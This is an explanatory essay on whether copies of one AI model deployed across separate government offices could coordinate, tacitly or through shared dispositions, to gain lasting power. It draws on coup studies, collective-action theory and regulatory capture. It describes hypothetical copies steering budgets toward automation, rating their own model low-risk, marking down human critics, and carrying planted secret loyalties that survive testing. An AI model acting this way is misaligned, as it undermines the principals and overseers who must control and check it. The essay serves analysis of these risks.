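# Could many copies of one AI system coordinate to gain power inside institutions?

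## What is the worry about copies of one AI inside many institutions?

Companies and governments increasingly give office work to AI agents, which are programs that take a goal in plain language, work out the steps and carry them out by reading files, sending messages or filling in forms. Many of these agents run on language models from the same few firms, so unrelated offices often depend on the same model. The worry is that agents running on the same model, in institutions that ought to act separately or check each other, could together gain control that nobody meant to give them. Human conspirators have to find partners, agree on a plan and keep it secret. Agents that share a model might avoid some of that work, and in some conditions they might not need to communicate at all.

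### Models, copies and principals

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer adjusts the weights in small steps until the program's output comes close to the text and task results the developer wants. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. The developer or a cloud company can load them onto as many machines as customers will pay for, and each running instance is a copy.

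*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes an agent as a language model combined with tools, communication protocols and a memory system. Those additions differ from office to office, and so does the prompt, the text of instructions and documents that a copy receives. A copy with weights *w* and input *x* produces an output *y* with probability P(*y* | *x*, *w*). Two copies have the same *w*, so given the same *x* they have the same output probabilities, although their actual outputs may differ. Copies share dispositions in this sense, but one copy can't access another's memory, instructions or files unless somebody connects them.

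Copies in different offices also have different principals. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent ought to act. For a copy in an audit office that is the auditor, and not the developer, even though the developer's training shaped everything the copy tends to do. Between the two lies a supply chain, which Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, set out from a lawyer's point of view. A developer trains the model, one or more deployers adapt it to a particular use, and a user such as a bank puts it to work. No party along the chain has a complete picture. (A deployer that trains the model further also changes the weights a little, and its agents are then copies only approximately.)

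Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, the choice of what to achieve, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, the choice of how to achieve it, which the agent has. Five users can therefore give copies of one AI five unrelated goals, and the same weights will still shape how the copies pursue all of them.

### What counts as gaining power

Power accumulation is a lasting gain, unintended by the principal, in control over decisions, resources, information or appointments. Ordinary delegation does not count because it is intentional, as when a purchasing director lets an agent approve small orders. A single overstep does not count either if the agent loses its access the next morning, because the gain does not last. Under this definition, the control could go to the copies, their developer, a person behind the scenes or a supplier that the copies happen to favour.

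Control can change hands suddenly or slowly. In a coup, a group takes over the centres of command within hours or days, and everyone soon knows it. Copies attempting the equivalent would have to block payments or lock officials out of their systems at nearly the same moment. A slow gain works through appointments, budget lines and the selection of facts that reach the person in charge, and every step may be lawful. For example, an agent that drafts a department's budget might move 3% of the remaining staff money into automated services each year. No single draft would alarm a minister, but after ten years about 26% of the original staff money would have been moved.

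For copies in ordinary offices, a gradual gain in power looks more plausible than a sudden takeover. They handle drafts and shortlists all day but command no troops, and gradual drift doesn't depend on anyone acting at the right moment.

### Five offices, one model

In a hypothetical government, five offices run copies of one model. The offices answer to different principals, and two, the auditor and the regulator, exist partly to catch others' mistakes.

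| Office | Principal | What its copy does |
|---|---|---|
| Budget office | Finance minister | Drafts each department's allocation |
| Purchasing office | Head of procurement | Scores suppliers' bids |
| Recruitment office | Civil service commission | Screens applicants and drafts shortlists |
| Auditor | Parliament | Selects accounts to examine and drafts findings |
| Regulator | Independent board | Assesses the safety of software sold to public bodies |

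Suppose first that training has left the model with a tendency to reward good paperwork. The budget copy favours programmes with measurable targets, the purchasing copy favours bids with complete documents, and the recruitment copy shortlists people who have kept projects in order. The auditor's copy finds the files easy to follow, and the regulator's copy gets the test reports it needs. The five sets of decisions fit together well, though no copy aimed for that. Small suppliers with poor records may lose out, which could be a fault, but nobody has gained control, and any head of office can see the rule and change it.

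Now suppose the copies all slightly favour solutions that give more work to agents of the same kind. The budget copy moves money from staff posts to automated services. The purchasing copy gives higher scores to bids that rely on the same model, because their plans resemble those it would have produced. The recruitment copy marks down specialists with a record of challenging automated recommendations. The auditor's copy accepts the reasons for these decisions because it would have given the same ones, and the regulator's copy rates the model as low-risk. After several budget rounds, few people remain who could do the work without the model or judge whether it does the work well. Returning to human staff would cost more each year. The developer and its agents now have power over five institutions that no principal chose to give them.

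Human officials sign off on every step in this scenario, but that may not help much. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people in that position stop using their own judgement and approve whatever the system suggests.

### Three versions of the worry

The harmful pattern could have three quite different causes, and the files in the five offices might look the same whichever one produced it.

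**The copies share an aim of their own.** For this to be true, training must have left the model with a preference about how the world should go, for instance that AI systems should hold more responsibility. That preference must persist under five different sets of instructions and, at least in close cases, outweigh what each office has asked for. The developer must have failed to detect it in testing. Each copy also needs either some reason to expect the others to act likewise or a preference strong enough to act on alone. A failure in any of these conditions would weaken or break the scheme.

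**The copies secretly serve a person.** Somebody with access to the training process plants a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to favour a particular person or group. The loyalty must survive both testing and any later adaptation by deployers, and the copies must be able to work out from an audit file or a pile of applications which choice would help the beneficiary. They don't need to agree on anything among themselves, because the planter has coordinated them in advance. Successfully tampering with the weights once would affect all five offices, whereas a human plotter would have to recruit someone in each and risk exposure every time.

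**The copies have no common aim, but their similar behaviour adds up.** This version of the worry needs the fewest assumptions. The copies must lean the same way on related questions, their decisions must affect each other or draw on the same pool of money and posts, and nobody with a different outlook can be in a position to notice and correct the result. Suppose a purchasing copy wrongly passes one bad bid in ten, and an auditor misses one in ten of those mistakes. If their errors are independent, one bad bid in a hundred gets past both. If the auditor uses a copy that misses exactly what the purchasing copy missed, one bad bid in ten still gets through.

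Reid and colleagues' guide describes a failure of this type, "monoculture collapse", in which agents that run on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. They also warn that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. Their guide assumes that one organisation controls all the agents and can inspect how they interact, but no single organisation oversees the agents in all five offices.

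British financial authorities already treat the combined effect of similar decisions as a practical matter. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank is concerned about market volatility and pressure on liquidity, the ready cash that keeps markets working. *The Mills Review*, prepared for the Financial Conduct Authority, predicts that risks will move from harm within a single firm towards harm across the system as firms delegate more. A shared error among agents can do great damage, but it leads to an accumulation of power only if somebody gains lasting control from it, as the developer does in the story of the five offices.

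### Messages, tacit coordination and similarity

The simplest way for the copies to coordinate is to send each other messages. The purchasing copy might tell the auditor's copy what it plans to do, through a direct connection or a note in a shared folder. AI agents found and used shared channels in incidents during 2026.

Tacit coordination means matching one's actions to those of others without exchanging messages. For example, a copy that handles purchasing might be lenient with a supplier because it expects the auditor's copy not to object. It could expect this because of what the auditor's copy has visibly done before, or because one option stands out so clearly that each copy expects the other to pick it (a focal point).

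With mere similarity, expectations drop out altogether. Each copy would have made the same choice if the others had never existed.

Trading programs illustrate the difference between tacit coordination and similarity. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story, describes a Wharton School simulation of AI programs that trade with one another. The programs never communicate, but by repeatedly responding to each other's moves, they can gradually come to manipulate prices. This is tacit coordination, because each program's behavior depends on what the others do. The article also mentions programs that buy or sell at the same time because they respond to similar signals, which magnifies market swings. This is similarity, since the programs don't need to take each other into account.

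The trading programs also have no common aim, since each pursues its own profit. Tacit coordination is therefore possible without a shared goal, and a planted loyalty can work just because the copies are similar. Cutting every channel between the five offices would stop only the coordination that relies on messages. The copies could still be coordinating even if an investigator searched the logs and found no sign of a conspiracy.

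### How common the arrangement is

Some of the best figures come from finance, partly because surveys there cover regulators as well as firms. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* that 52% of financial firms were adopting agents, although more than half of those were still running pilots. OpenAI supplied models to 76% of the firms and 48% of the regulators. Since 24% of regulators used no general-purpose model, OpenAI supplied about 63% of those that did. The survey covered 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions, including 130 central banks and other regulators, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026).

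Organisations that share a supplier may not share a model, since OpenAI sells several, and many organisations buy from more than one developer. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 large companies and found that 78% used OpenAI's models in production, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. But 81% of the companies were testing or using three or more model families, according to the firm's own account, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. Five offices that all rely on one model and nothing else would be an extreme case.

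These institutions would also delegate more to AI than most organisations do. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that 18% of businesses with ten or more staff used language models in June 2026, and that only a tenth of the businesses using any AI used it extensively. Among 105 British financial firms that answered detailed questions from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% had deployed agents but just 2% had given any of them broad autonomy, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

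The 2% figure is reassuring about a sudden seizure of power, which would require agents that can act before anyone stops them. It is much less reassuring about slow gains, because the copies in the five offices only draft, score and shortlist, and 80% of the firms in the British survey already used agents to support decisions.

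## Why do people find it hard to seize power together?

We need to know what stops people from gaining power together to judge whether copies of an AI could do it more easily. Military coups offer some of the best evidence. They are sudden and well documented, and they happen inside an institution whose members could stop them. A handful of officers usually starts a coup, and the rest of the armed forces then have a few hours to join, resist or wait.

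Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on data on 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, and on 300 hours of interviews with participants. The interviews covered ten attempts in Ghana, according to Singh's post for Good Authority. About half of all attempts failed. In a Democracy Paradox interview, *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh said there were around ten attempts a year during the Cold War, of which around five succeeded.

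Those odds make coups look easier than they are, because they count only plots that reached open action. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, quotes Singh's definition of a coup attempt, which requires an explicit action by some part of the armed forces or police and excludes conspiracies. Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, also leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments have a motive to invent them. In October 2000, for instance, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can tell whether they would have acted. Both datasets therefore omit plots that collapsed because somebody talked or because nobody would join.

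### Battle, election or coordination game

There are two older explanations of who wins a coup. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, associates the first with the strategist Edward Luttwak. On this view, a coup is like a battle, and the side with better tactics, speed and secrecy tends to win. On the second view, a coup is like an election among officers, each of whom backs the side he agrees with.

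Singh argues that coups are decided neither by force, like battles, nor by popularity, like elections. In August 1991 the Soviet officials who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were weak and that soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt their own troops and called off the attack on parliament. Most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. The statistical evidence against the election view is less direct. Polls don't exist for most of these countries and years, so Singh used economic growth as a stand-in for a government's popularity. Good Authority reports that growth predicted neither whether a coup would occur nor whether it would succeed.

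Singh instead sees a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person does best by doing what the others do. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the book models this with a standard game in which two players want different outcomes but would both rather make the same choice than opposite ones. In the version below, the first officer wants the coup to succeed, the second wants the government to survive, and both dread a civil war. The numbers are illustrative, and the first in each cell is the first officer's payoff.

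| | Second officer backs the coup | Second officer backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| **First officer backs the coup** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First officer backs the government** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the second officer thinks the first will back the coup with probability *q*. Backing the coup is then worth *q* to the second officer, and backing the government is worth 2(1 − *q*). If *q* is above two thirds, the second officer does better by joining the coup, despite preferring that the government survive. The first officer, who prefers the coup, does better by joining if they think the chance that the second will back it is above one third. So an officer's preference affects how much persuasion they need, but a strong enough belief about what the other will do can override it.

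### Ghana, 17 April 1967

Three junior officers tried to remove Ghana's National Liberation Council fourteen months after it had taken power in a coup. *Ghana's unforgettable dates! Second quarter* (Frimpong, 2024), an account by a retired brigadier general, names them as Lieutenants Arthur and Yeboah and Second Lieutenant Osei-Poku, and puts their force at 120 men from a reconnaissance squadron based at Ho.

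The squadron drove to the capital, Accra, by night in armoured vehicles. The Legon Observer (1967), a Ghanaian fortnightly, asked how the squadron had got past so many police posts and army camps. The council's chairman answered that the officers had used "operational movements" as cover, so the police saw no reason to report them. The plotters of 1966 had used a similar cover, sending their troops out on a supposed exercise that became a coup at four in the morning.

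At 6 a.m., Arthur announced over Radio Ghana that he had taken over the country, according to EAUMF's *NLC member Lt. Gen. Emmanuel Kotoka killed in coup attempt*. Yeboah killed Lieutenant General Kotoka, the commander of the armed forces. At 10 a.m., a captain from the same squadron announced that the coup had failed.

For those four hours a small unit had held off an army that mostly did not support it. The Legon Observer blamed soldiers who preferred to "watch events" and join the winning side, and called for their dismissal. But in a coordination game, waiting makes sense even for a brave and loyal officer, because resisting alone achieves little and may start a fight between units. Singh argues that the plotters came close to winning because they had created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from opposing them. The attempt ended when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested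 the plotters, and The Strategy Bridge's reviewer, Beth Rabinowitz, concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging. Both can be right, since uncertainty accounts for the long inaction and loyalty helps explain why some officers eventually acted.

Failure brought severe punishment. In May a firing squad executed Arthur and Yeboah in front of a crowd of about 20,000, as Reuters' *Ghana* (1967) reported. Osei-Poku received a 30-year sentence.

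### Making success look certain

If officers join the side they expect to win, plotters should spend their first hours convincing them that the coup will succeed, which explains why plotters rush to the radio station. Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019) reproduces an interview in which Singh says that an officer has to believe that the coup will succeed and that all the other officers believe it too. A broadcast can achieve both because everybody hears it at the same moment and knows that the others are listening. A message that spreads from phone to phone doesn't give officers that assurance, and it travels too slowly for an event that lasts hours.

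Coup plotters who ask for help reveal that they need it, so they do better to claim success. "What you say is 'We've already won,'" Singh explained in remarks that the Kellogg Institute quotes. The claim is more convincing when a well-known general makes it in person, because people assume that a general would not take that risk without good reason to expect success. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters instead had a newscaster read an anonymous statement, a mistake Singh discusses in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*. Governments can use the same method. In 1981, King Juan Carlos of Spain appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits the broadcast with defeating it.

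A bluff works only on people who can't check it. In Togo in November 1966, a lawyer named Noel Kutuklui occupied the radio station and declared that the army was behind an uprising. According to *The Barrel of a Gun* (First, 1970), this was apparently false. Soldiers knew what their own army was doing, and they cleared the demonstrators off the streets.

Shared beliefs also limit what plotters can make others expect. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 assured colleagues that the whole army was with them. But everyone assumed that soldiers would not follow them while Hitler lived, so the news that he had survived ruined the plot. In Japan in February 1936, some officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor, whom both sides regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush them. Orbach takes these cases as evidence that ideology matters more than Singh allows.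 They can also fit the coordination theory, since an officer may need to predict what others believe without believing it himself.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the interviews. Sutton (2016), in a review titled *Seizing Power*, notes that the statistical evidence depends on two correlations. Coups succeed more often when senior officers lead them and when earlier coups in the country have succeeded. Generals may be more convincing, but they also command more troops, so the first correlation would fit the battle theory equally well. Seven of the eight cases that Singh studied in depth come from Ghana. There is good evidence that officers watch each other and often move together, but weaker evidence that controlling expectations usually decides who wins.

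### When joining pays

A simple calculation shows why waiting is so attractive. Suppose an officer gains *B* by joining a coup that succeeds, loses *C* by joining one that fails, and gets nothing either way by staying out. If the chance of success is *p*, joining is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. That is positive only if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If the officer gains *B* = 10 from success and loses *C* = 40 from failure, he should join only if the chance of success is above 40/50, or 80%. The loss can easily be four times the gain when failure means a firing squad and success means a promotion. If he knew only that about half of all attempts succeed, he would not join.

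New rulers may punish those who held back. If someone who stays out of a successful coup loses *D*, the threshold falls to *C* / (*B* + *C* + *D*), and with *D* = 30 it drops from 80% to 50%. A convincing victory announcement therefore raises *p* and also reminds listeners of *D*. Existing rulers make success less likely, for instance by setting up a second armed force beside the army.

The chance of success also depends on how many others join, and they are making the same calculation. Suppose every officer in a garrison will join a coup only if he thinks it has at least an 80% chance of success, and the coup would certainly succeed if all of them joined. If each expects the rest to join, they all join and the coup succeeds. If each expects the rest to hold back, nobody joins, even if they all want the government gone and have the same weapons as in the first case.

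### Leaving the risk to others

An officer who stays out of a coup often shares the benefits if it succeeds. If the coup raises army pay, for example, officers who took no part get the raise too. The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group's success benefits all its members, each would prefer that the others do the work. One member's effort makes little difference in a large group, so a self-interested member withholds it and hopes to enjoy the result. This free riding can leave a group idle even if every member would gain from acting together.

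The problem is worse in larger groups. Suppose one person could secure a benefit worth 1,000 to the whole group at a personal cost of 50. If ten people share the benefit equally, that person receives 100 and should go ahead alone. If a hundred people share it, each receives only 10, and nobody has a reason to do it alone. People in small groups also notice more easily when someone does nothing.

Free riding also raises the joining threshold. If a bystander to a successful coup receives *F*, joining adds only *B* − *F*. Ignoring any punishment for staying out, the threshold becomes *C* / (*B* − *F* + *C*). With *B* = 10, *C* = 40 and *F* = 8, the officer needs a 95% chance of success to join.

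Olson himself developed the main reply to his argument, which is that organisers can offer selective rewards that go only to those who contribute. Trade unions and professional associations do this when they reserve insurance or legal help for members. Coup leaders can hand out offices and ranks. First recounts that after soldiers killed Togo's president in 1963, the former master sergeant who had led them made himself colonel and commander of the army, and a former sergeant became a major. Rewards this large shrink *F* relative to *B* and give ambitious people a reason to go first.

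But a plotter can deliver such rewards only after winning, so recruits must trust a promise that no court will enforce. The winners may also betray each other. Two years after the Togolese coup, the new major ousted the new colonel and took his post.

### Hidden preferences and sudden cascades

A plotter also has to find people who want the same thing, and under a harsh ruler they have good reason not to show it. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly supporting what one privately opposes, which people do when they would lose their job, their freedom or their life for being honest. An official who hates the government may believe he is alone even if his office is full of people who feel the same. Asking them would tell him little, because a frightened colleague will give the same answer as a loyal one, and it is dangerous because the loyal one may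 report the question.

Hidden opposition can come into the open very suddenly, so unpopular rulers are not as safe as Kuran's argument seems to imply. This point is also central to his own account. Suppose each of ten officials will protest once enough others have done so. One needs nobody else to go first, two need 2 others, and the remaining seven need 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first official protests and nobody joins, because everyone else needs at least 2 others. Now suppose the only change is that one of the two who needed 2 others becomes a little angrier and needs only 1. That official joins the first, the pair bring in a third, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Kuran used this reasoning in "Now Out of Never" (1991) to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including those who took part.

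Plotters use a coup broadcast to try to start this kind of cascade by making people believe that the early steps have already happened. Before the broadcast, they cannot protest in public to find out who would follow, so they have to approach people one at a time. The Legon Observer quotes one of the leaders of Ghana's 1966 coup, who recalled discussing a plan with a battalion commander and persuading him to turn an exercise of about a thousand men into a coup. That one conversation offered the plotters a whole battalion, but it could also have ended in arrest.

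### How secrecy decays

Each recruit who strengthens a plot might also expose it, by informing the authorities, confiding in a friend or leaving a document in the wrong place. Suppose a coup has 50 plotters, and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking the plot beforehand. The chance that none of them leaks it is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the plot has about a 64% chance of leaking.

The 2% is an assumption, and good data on real leak rates would be hard to collect because the standard datasets leave out failed conspiracies. But at any similar rate, a leak becomes much more likely as more people know the plan. With ten plotters, the chance of a leak would be 18%. If all 123 men in the Ghanaian force of 1967 had known the plan, the chance would have been 92%, compared with 6% if only the three officers knew. Plotters can use many soldiers without having to trust them by telling them that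 they are going on an exercise. The risk also grows with time. If the 2% applied to each month instead of the whole period, ten people who plotted for six months would face a 70% chance of a leak.

All these figures assume that each person chooses independently. Suppose instead that the 50 plotters are so alike, and in such similar situations, that either all of them leak or none does. The chance that the plot leaks then falls from 64% to 2%. The average number of leakers per plot is still one, but the leaks are concentrated in fewer plots. With partial correlation, the chance is somewhere in between. It is about 33% if the plotters all act alike in half of cases and independently in the other half.

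Correlation has a similar effect on joining. Suppose a scheme needs five offices to cooperate, and each has a 50% chance of doing so. If they choose independently, all five cooperate about 3% of the time. If their choices always match, all five cooperate half the time and all five refuse the other half. Matching removes the occasional dissenter on whom a human institution often depends, but it doesn't make any single office more willing. If each office had only a 1% chance of cooperating, the scheme's chance of winning over all five could not exceed 1%, even with perfect matching.

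People in an institution rarely all respond the same way to a chance to seize power. Officers from one regiment may share a grievance, but they differ in courage, family ties and what they stand to lose. The choices of copies of one model could be much more closely correlated if the copies received similar inputs. This would weaken the protection that human institutions get, without designing it, from differences between people.

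### Agreeing on a plan and carrying it out

Willing and discreet partners still have to agree on what to do. Members of one plot may have different motives. Democracy Paradox reports that Singh found these motives hard to establish even after interviews of about six hours, and that some officers justified a coup by events that took place after they had begun to plan it. A group that agrees on removing a president may disagree about the successor, the date or the use of force. Members can settle some of these questions by choosing an option that stands out, but they have to discuss the rest, which creates more chances for a leak.

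People seizing power together have to act in several places at nearly the same time. In Ghana in 1966, the plotters sent men to the radio station, the president's headquarters and the seat of government, and some of the troops had set out from the north a day earlier. In Turkey in 2016, the tasks the rebels failed at made their successes less useful. They took a major television station but failed to shut down CNN Türk in time, as Singh told On the Media. They had also failed to kill President Erdoğan, who spoke to the country on CNN Türk through an aide's phone.

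### Six costs of acting together

People who want to gain power together therefore face six coordination costs:

1. **Finding partners:** they must discover who shares their aim, although such people have reason to hide it and a wrong approach may reach an informer.
2. **Agreeing on a plan:** they must settle on one goal, method and time, even if each of them would have chosen differently.
3. **Trusting:** each must believe that the others will act when the moment comes and will keep their promises afterwards.
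4. **Sharing the burden:** somebody must accept the risk and the effort, although others may enjoy the result without contributing.
5. **Keeping secrets:** they must stay silent until they act, while every new member and every extra month makes a leak more likely.
6. **Dividing the work:** they must give each task to someone able to do it and fit the tasks together in time, because one gap can undo the rest.

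## How do officials gain power over an institution without seizing it?

Officials who gain power slowly avoid most of the problems that coup plotters face. They already hold their posts, have no plot to hide, and face no severe punishment if a budget request fails. They gain control through ordinary office work, sometimes without meaning to. An AI agent does much of the same work. It reports facts, lists options, recommends people and suppliers, and takes over tasks that staff may then forget how to do. Theories about human officials can help identify which of these tasks might give lasting control to an agent or the company behind it.

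### Rules that serve the industry

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is normally "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit, though governments usually present it as a restraint. Established firms most want protection from newcomers, because new firms would soon arrive to share any cash subsidy. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

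Voters tolerate this because learning about a bad rule is more trouble for them than the rule itself. Stigler estimated that American oil import quotas cost at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 per American, too little to make studying oil policy worthwhile, whereas the refiners had good reason to follow every detail and offer politicians votes and money.

Some of Stigler's evidence is striking. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. His evidence on occupational licensing is thin. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations won protective licences earlier, and only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The article became the standard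 reference for "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

An AI agent in a regulator's office has no votes or campaign money to offer, but it can influence what people notice. If a board relies on a copy's summary to learn about a software supplier, a costly concession may look too small to discuss. Companies could also try to influence the agent. A supplier that learned which phrases the regulator's model rates highly would have less need to persuade an official.

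### Costs that only the bureau knows

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that officials want larger budgets, since pay, reputation, power and the ability to do good tend to grow with a budget. A government bureau offers the legislature a whole programme for a whole budget, rather than selling its services one at a time, and the legislature can accept or reject the offer.

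In Niskanen's example, the first unit of a service is worth 200 to citizens and each further unit is worth a little less, so that the value of the last unit is 200 − *Q* when output is *Q*. The cost per unit is 75 + 0.25*Q*. A competitive industry would produce 100 units, at which point the last unit is worth its price of 100. Citizens would pay 10,000 for services worth 15,000. The bureau instead expands until the total value only just covers the total cost:

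200*Q* − *Q*²/2 = 75*Q* + 0.25*Q*²

This gives about 167 units, which cost 19,444 and are worth the same amount. Citizens gain nothing overall, but an auditor would find no waste because the bureau produces that output as cheaply as possible.

In the same model, stronger demand leads to waste. If the first unit were worth 400, the bureau would produce 400 units on a budget of 80,000, although 70,000 would be enough. Niskanen warned that an analyst looking for the spare 10,000 should expect no help from the bureau, because it has no incentive to know its minimum costs or to reveal them. Miller and Moe say the bureau has an effective monopoly over information about its true costs.

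A copy that drafts budgets earns no salary and may not care about the size of its department. But a bias in its estimates will survive, with or without a motive, if nobody else can recalculate them. If the estimates left out the cost of checking automated work, for example, automation would look cheaper than it is in every year's budget.

Agents could also weaken the bureau's monopoly. Niskanen thought outsiders would need to do an extraordinary amount of analysis to reconstruct a bureau's costs, and agents make analysis much easier. His preferred remedy was to let bureaus compete to provide the same service and forbid them to collude. Competition helps a legislature because a rival's lower estimate exposes an inflated one. If copies of one model drafted both estimates, they could contain the same mistake without any collusion.

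### Servants who become indispensable

In *Oligarchy*, extracts from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, the sociologist Robert Michels asked why socialist parties and trade unions that believed in equality ended up under the control of a few leaders. He argued first that ten thousand members can't meet often enough to run anything, so they hire someone. At first this employee carries out instructions, and any member may inspect the accounts. As the work grows more complicated, the members settle for summary reports, and the employee starts to decide things without asking them. Michels thought this was inevitable, even in sincerely democratic groups.

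Experience then makes the leader hard to replace. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned their seats in a dispute with party members over the general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them, which strengthened the deputies' position. Leaders also learned to win votes by choosing how to word the question.

Agents fit the early part of this account well. A head of procurement who once read every bid may come to read a one-page summary of each, then just a ranked list, and eventually only the top three. By then, the person or agent that draws up the list has already made most of the decision. An agent can also become hard to remove without threatening to resign. If the staff who could do its work have left, the office will hesitate to switch it off, and the developer can raise the price. The comparison is weaker when an office can replace one supplier's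 agent with another's in an afternoon. A department that keeps its own records and a few people able to judge the work would be in a far better position than Michels's party members, who had no substitute leaders ready.

### Controlling what others can't predict

The French sociologist Michel Crozier found in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* that detailed rules can make this problem worse. He studied two French organisations, which he called the Clerical Agency and the Industrial Monopoly, where rules covered nearly everything. Employees moved up to a higher grade by examination, and got jobs within a grade largely by seniority. Supervisors could not reward or punish their subordinates, so they had little power over them.

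No set of rules covers every event, and people who controlled a remaining source of uncertainty gained power over everyone it affected. The fewer such sources remained, the more power each one gave. Crozier reports that in many French public agencies, a low-ranking employee's opinion could decide an important matter because that person happened to hold the right position. Experts benefited most because nobody could write exact rules for their work. When results were poor, managers added more rules and centralised further, which strengthened the experts again.

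An office could repeat this mistake with AI. Suppose it worries about bias and makes its human recruiters follow a strict checklist, but still lets an AI agent judge which applicants have "relevant experience". The agent then has the only discretion left in the process. But managers can test the agent in a way Crozier's experts would never have accepted, by running it on a thousand old applications to see how it tends to decide. This removes some of the uncertainty that this kind of power depends on.

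### Autonomy earned through reputation

Agencies can also gain power by being good at their work. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) describes how Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the US Department of Agriculture, won control of the national forest reserves through a 1905 act that the Speaker of the House opposed. Pinchot had persuaded much of the press that his bureau knew more about forests than anyone else. He had also gathered supporters with little in common, including women's clubs, ranchers and the Sierra Club. He then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that Congress had not anticipated when it passed the act, and Congress did little to stop him.

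Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when it acts as it wishes and politicians defer to it, even though they would prefer something else. Autonomy was "not captured but earned", Carpenter writes, and earning it takes a reputation for doing what nobody else can do and support from many different groups. Legal authority is not enough, since the Interior Department managed vast lands and billions of dollars in pensions but had little political power.

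Deference to AI agents could grow in much the same way, and some of it would be deserved. An agent that finds errors people miss ought to have more influence over the accounts. The danger is that trust earned on one task may spread to tasks on which nobody has tested the agent. An auditor's copy might be excellent at spotting duplicate invoices but poor at judging whether a department needs its automated services, and a busy auditor may trust it on both. Pinchot's bureau had to earn its own reputation, but copies could inherit one, because one office's good experience with a model gives the next office a reason to trust it.

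### When is it capture?

The main objection to capture theory is that all these stories are easy to tell after the fact. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers use capture to explain almost any regulatory failure. A favourite piece of evidence is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because he expected the commission that regulated the railways to adopt the railways' point of view as it aged. But the letter contains only a prediction by an interested observer, so it doesn't show how the commission behaved.

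People also tend to see capture when they lose. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, collected the views of interest groups involved in 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. She gave them all the same definition of capture, but groups in the same process still disagreed about whether it had occurred, and those that didn't get their way were more likely to say it had.

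Carpenter and Moss propose a stricter definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes. Regulation must move away from the public interest and towards the industry's, consistently or repeatedly, and it must do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An accuser therefore has to establish three things:

1. what the public interest required;
2. that decisions repeatedly departed from it in the industry's favour;
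3. that the industry meant to bring this about and succeeded.

A match between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes is not enough to show that the industry has captured the agency. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, note that the public and the industry sometimes want the same thing, or that an agency may have had sound reasons to give some firms more weight. They want researchers to identify the mechanism of capture and rule out such alternatives. The public interest is also hard to define, and ProMarket suggests the legislature's intent as one workable benchmark. For the five offices that share a model, the benchmark could be each principal's written instructions.

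The strict definition of capture requires intent, so it can miss cases where AI makes the decisions. If copies favour their developer's products because of an accident of training, the developer didn't intend it, and the definition doesn't apply. It could still be power accumulation, which doesn't require such intent. Causation is easier to test with AI than with people such as Pinchot, because historians can't rerun the Congress of 1905 without him. An office can submit two versions of the same bid that differ only in wording and see whether the score changes.

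### Do models prefer what models write?

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used a design borrowed from studies of job discrimination, in which employers receive matched applications that differ in one respect. Language models chose between consumer products, academic papers and films described either by people or by language models. They tended to choose the option that a model had described, and did so more than human judges. This comparison matters because the machine-written descriptions might simply have been better.

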